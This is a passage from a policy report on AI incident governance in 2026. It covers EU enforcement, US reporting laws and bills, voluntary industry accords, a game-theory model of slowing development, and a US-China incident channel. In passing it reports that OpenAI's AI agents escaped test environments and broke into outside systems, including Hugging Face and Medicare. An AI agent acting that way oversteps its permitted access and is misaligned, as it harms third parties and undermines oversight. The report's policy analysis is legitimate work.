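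The case will probably depend on the research exclusion, and people at the Commission have described its position differently. One official told the press that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader argument, that the company failed to assess the risks during its internal research. Under the narrower argument, the company is responsible only from the moment of the escape, when there may be little left to prevent. The broader argument would also cover the decisions that made the escape possible, but it is harder to reconcile with an exclusion for research.

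Four members of the European Parliament think the current rules don't apply to the testing phase. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act and supports strong enforcement, so his doubts are more telling than a company's would be. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* also reports that he considers the AI Office, with about 125 staff, far too small. Access can also be slow. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders.

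The Commission may get useful answers even without winning the argument about testing, because a company that misleads it in response to a request risks a fine for that alone. The company could object that the request exceeds the Commission's powers, but it would then have to explain publicly why it did not want to describe its test.

### Old federal law and attempts at a new one

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to report AI incidents, but older laws still apply to them. Reuters reported on September 30 that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

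The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer promises to isolate its dangerous tests and doesn't, the FTC could argue that the promise deceived customers. Unlike a senator writing a letter, the FTC can require any company in the industry to hand over documents. But it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and an order against one developer doesn't bind the others.

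In July the FTC also joined the campaign against state AI laws, seeking comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

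Federal attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws he considered onerous, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Informal pressure worked better in Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how a bill requiring incident reports within 15 days died in the state senate after the White House wrote to the senate's majority leader.

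In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers objected. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits and stop states from adding their own duties in those areas. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of mid-September, none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached a vote of the full House.

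The FRONTIER Act would also fill a gap that RAND's players encountered when they tried to shut down rogue machines. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the order covers internal use, it could apply to a test. But an official would struggle to meet this high standard on the first day of an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

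Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a federal minimum and let states keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting, and that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Members of both parties also started an AI safety caucus that plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress.

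No law had come of this by early December. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 of 435 representatives. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump prefers voluntary commitments such as September's White House accord. If he vetoed a bill, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah lawmaker, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

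### What reporting laws cost and what they miss

No law required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, which is a good argument for making such reports compulsory. A legal duty also keeps a company that wants to be open from looking worse than competitors that stay quiet. If several developers report to one office, its staff may notice that the developers share a faulty test. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly argues for starting with transparency because it gives lawmakers evidence for later rules without halting the technology's development.

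Industry's main objection is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which do not concern frontier developers. New York requires little more in an incident report than a date, a short description, and the reasons the incident qualifies. Writing one costs very little compared with the search of old records that OpenAI was already paying for in October.

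Audits are more expensive, and it is less clear what they would achieve. Matt Schruers, who heads the same trade group, says lawmakers must first decide what an audit measures and against which standard. In Illinois, much of the standard will be the developer's own safety framework, according to Carahsoft, so a company that makes vague promises could pass easily. The law forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can still look for a lenient one. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the public gets a summary of the audit report, but the state can ask for the full version. This gives officials at least a chance to notice a lenient auditor.

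The state offices that receive these reports would need expertise to examine them, and they mostly do other work. In California and Illinois they prepare for emergencies such as floods, and in New York the department regulates banks and insurers. New York charges large developers a fee to cover the costs of their disclosure statements. This is a sensible start, but the state will have to compete with those same companies to hire people who can read an agent's logs. A state could instead pay an outside laboratory to examine the few reports that look serious.

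Conflicting state rules are less of a concern here than elsewhere in AI policy. Schruers' example of a contradiction was about online age checks. The frontier laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. A developer that reports to all three states within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. According to Wilson Sonsini, California and New York can accept a federal standard in place of their own incident reporting, and Illinois can too if that standard also matches its risk assessment and audit requirements. The governors want Washington to oversee risks that cross state lines but want to keep their authority over how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

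The hardest objection to answer is that the definitions miss real incidents. California's law was in force throughout 2026, but its wording probably did not require anyone to report a break-in like the one at Medicare. Lawmakers may have wanted to avoid too many trivial reports, but a small office could read 100 short reports in a few weeks. OpenAI had notified roughly that many organisations by October.

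A simpler rule would require developers to report whenever an agent enters a computer outside the company without permission, regardless of the harm. Engineers can usually tell from the logs whether this happened, without predicting how bad the consequences might have been. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for a federal law comes fairly close, since it lists loss of control over autonomous agents among the incidents that developers must report promptly. But it covers only "material" incidents, and if companies decide what is material, a break-in that injures nobody could again go unreported.

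## Voluntary accords, outside evaluators and the US-China channel

Congress had not passed a law binding every AI developer in the country, so in 2026 AI companies and the White House turned to voluntary promises. The American and Chinese governments also agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Many people in the industry now think development may have to slow down, but that no company can risk doing so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each gain by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

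### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, can each either race or slow down to work on safety. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, in invented numbers, with Alpha's payoff first.

| | Beta slows | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Alpha races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Beta slows, Alpha gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If Beta races, Alpha gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing. So Alpha races whatever it expects Beta to do. Beta reasons the same way, so both race and get 3 each, when they could each have had 6 by slowing.

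A promise does not by itself change these numbers. Even if Alpha fully trusts Beta's promise to slow down, Alpha still gains 2 by racing. Alpha would have reason to keep its own promise only if breaking it meant losing more than 2, perhaps because staff would resign or customers would leave.

An outside inspector can deter cheating without any fine. Suppose both companies have agreed to slow down, and an inspector has a probability p of catching Alpha racing early enough for Beta to race too. If Alpha is caught, it gets 3 instead of 8, so cheating is worth 8(1 − p) + 3p = 8 − 5p on average. That is less than the 6 Alpha gets by keeping the agreement if p is above 0.4. But the inspector must be able to tell Beta, because if she reports only to Alpha's management, Beta won't know to respond.

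A legal penalty changes the payoffs directly. If racing brings an expected fine of more than 2, slowing down is better whatever the rival does. The fine itself has to be above 10 if the chance of being caught is 20 percent, but only above 2.5 if the chance is 80 percent, so better inspection allows smaller fines.

Some executives say they would slow down if others did, which seems to describe a different game. If they mean it, racing alone must be worth less than 6 to them, perhaps because they are afraid of what they would build. If it is worth 5, Alpha should slow down when it thinks Beta is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, and a believable promise from Beta could be enough. Coordination gets harder with more companies because, as with the treaties in Intelligence Rising, each additional party makes it more likely that at least one will cheat.

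### What people in the industry offered

| Arrangement (2026) | What was promised | Who checks | After a breach | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier, July 28 | Nothing; employees asked the US government for help | Nobody | There is no promise to break | The government had commissioned a study of how to control models |
| Embedded evaluators, September 12 | Anthropic and OpenAI would let outside assessors work inside them | The assessors | Probably bad publicity | Unclear whether any had started |
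| White House accord, September 29 | Six companies would monitor their models and hire auditors | Auditors the companies hire, and their own boards | No stated penalty | Deadlines set, none of them yet due |

In the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when Willison wrote about it soon afterwards.

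The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers are not asking for a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that they believe the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace across the industry. They want those tools in place before anyone agrees to slow down. This is a sensible order, because a pause that nobody can verify favours whoever is most willing to cheat. *AI 2040* reached the same conclusion and added a crash programme for verification to its story.

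Some signers could do part of this without the US government's permission. A chief executive, for example, could let outsiders see how much computing power each training run uses, and Amodei soon offered something similar.

The Decoder describes his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, as a call for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw a model that failed.

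Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps: developers would accept embedded evaluators, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

The two companies chose the step that least harms their competitive position, since having an evaluator on site doesn't slow either of them down. This step would still be valuable if it made a later agreement possible. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can also break antitrust law, so the companies would probably want the government's approval before coordinating their pace.

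How much an embedded evaluator would achieve depends on the terms. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. A permanent evaluator under the same restriction might not be able to publish more than they did, even though it would see more. Companies will not want an evaluator to reveal their training methods to competitors, so the evaluator could publish only the answers to a few agreed questions, such as whether the company has started a training run above a certain size, which is most of what Beta needs to know.

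### The White House accord

Pichai of Google, Musk of xAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed the one-page accord with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, a team that makes sure the controls work, and an external auditor. The fourth layer is board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

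On December 3 administration officials met company representatives and set dates for the next steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The committee could be reviewing standards finished the same day, with help from an auditor hired a month earlier. The board would learn much more from a second review in the summer.

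The controls at least target what went wrong in 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models so that they don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which describes the attacks on Hugging Face and Medicare well. But none of the companies promised to slow down. In terms of the example, the accord could raise the 3 in the bottom corner of the table by making it less dangerous for both companies to race, but they would still have the same reason to race.

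The accord also sets no penalty for companies that break it. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that it seems to have no legal force. Open Magazine reports that Washington was considering making it legally binding, although Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. Even if the FTC treated a broken promise as deception, the accord is so short that a company would have plenty of room to argue that it complied.

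### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more, including Nvidia and IBM, followed in September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that the companies had agreed to internal and external testing but would face no punishment if they didn't follow through.

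Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. The average score was a little above 50 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and most scored zero. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, since it may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept them.

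At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits in those frameworks. Anybody can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company would stop. Each company can also change its own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the 16, dropped its promise to pause in cases where it has no significant lead.

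The 2026 accord has firmer dates than these earlier promises and includes a named role for an auditor. The auditor could produce the evidence that was missing in 2023 if the companies let the public see some of it.

### Clayton's task force

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry, according to the AFP report *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

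The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do, so its report is due in February 2027. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas, including "model control and accountability", according to the conservative site RedState (*Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). The task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

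It is unclear what the group could do to a company that failed to report. El Cronista found in October that nothing released so far gave the group a role in enforcing the accord, though Clayton has said it set out a way to make sure the companies comply. The individual members have more power than the group. Ferguson's agency can demand documents, and a company that hopes for Pentagon contracts has a reason to stay on good terms with Michael. But this pressure depends on who holds those jobs, and a company can't know in advance what a breach would lead to.

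Clayton has compared his approach to the early days of aviation, when, he said, the government promoted both flying and safety. Amodei also draws on aviation, but his model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. Clayton's task force has no comparable power over AI models. He argues that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

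### The argument about slowing down

Trump opposes a slowdown mainly because Chinese companies could use it to catch up. Clayton agrees, and has rejected a pause on more advanced models. Their argument is a fair objection to the two-company example. If Alpha and Beta are both American and slow down together, a Chinese rival that keeps racing may get the payoff of 8, and an American fine wouldn't apply to that rival.

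The strength of the objection depends on how far ahead the Americans are and how long they would slow down. A company with a one-year lead could slow down for two months and still be ahead. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, American companies could slow down somewhat and keep their lead, though Chinese developers may be closer in models than in chips. Bessent, however, concludes that American companies need their lead to defend against cyberattacks that use Chinese models.

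The US government has also slowed companies down. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions affected access to models more than they affected research, but they show that the government can delay a leading company without a new law.

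Zuckerberg doubts that the whole industry needs to slow down, and cites Meta's decision to delay a model. At the signing of the accord, he stressed that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. But a company that wants its customers' confidence has less reason to protect outsiders, such as people whose servers its agents might enter during a test. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounds more worried. In a November essay, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

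OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, Reuters reported. Of the positions here, this fits the payoff table best, because a law would also bind companies that refuse to sign voluntary accords. The same rules could benefit OpenAI if small competitors found them harder to afford. Amodei, defending the laws he supports, has pointed out that lawmakers often exempt companies with low revenue, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute that these exemptions spare them the burden.

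Critics also accuse Amodei of wanting rules that would protect Anthropic's position. The blogger saanyaojha replies in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem* that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. This is some evidence of sincerity, but a company that is behind may also gain if regulators slow the leader. Stronger evidence is that he is asking for an agency that could block Anthropic's own models, a few of which the government has already restricted.

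Other critics reject self-policing altogether. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded to Wang's essay by calling for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. She thinks Congress can't wait until 2027. Her proposal would need a way to detect secret training, so she and the employees who signed the letter want some of the same tools.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

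US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

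RAND's players had wanted a private channel like this before a crisis, but the two governments still have to decide what to use it for. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state media, proposed starting the November talks with these questions. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a serious risk, then on which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report one.

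Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and officials in Beijing think the attack is as likely to have been deliberate as accidental. A phone call from Washington denying responsibility shouldn't change their minds, since a guilty government would call too. But suppose the Americans also sent the agents' logs, and a guilty government could produce convincing logs only one time in five, while an innocent one always could. Convincing logs would then lower the probability that the attack was deliberate from 50 percent to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17 percent.

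The company would have the logs, though, and might not know it had anything to report. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the White House would have had nothing useful to tell Beijing for the nine days OpenAI took to connect its agents to the attack. The channel therefore depends on developers reporting quickly to the government, which the task force has demanded but no federal law requires.

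Trump and Xi met again on November 19, in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against the risks of AI and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements from the talks. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which is hard to reconcile with his opposition to them at home.

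These talks don't require either country to slow down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that anything like an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A working channel could still keep an accident from starting a war, even if the two governments disagree about the race.

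The working-level dialogue was separate from the presidents' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for November 27. On November 24, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned and suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place.
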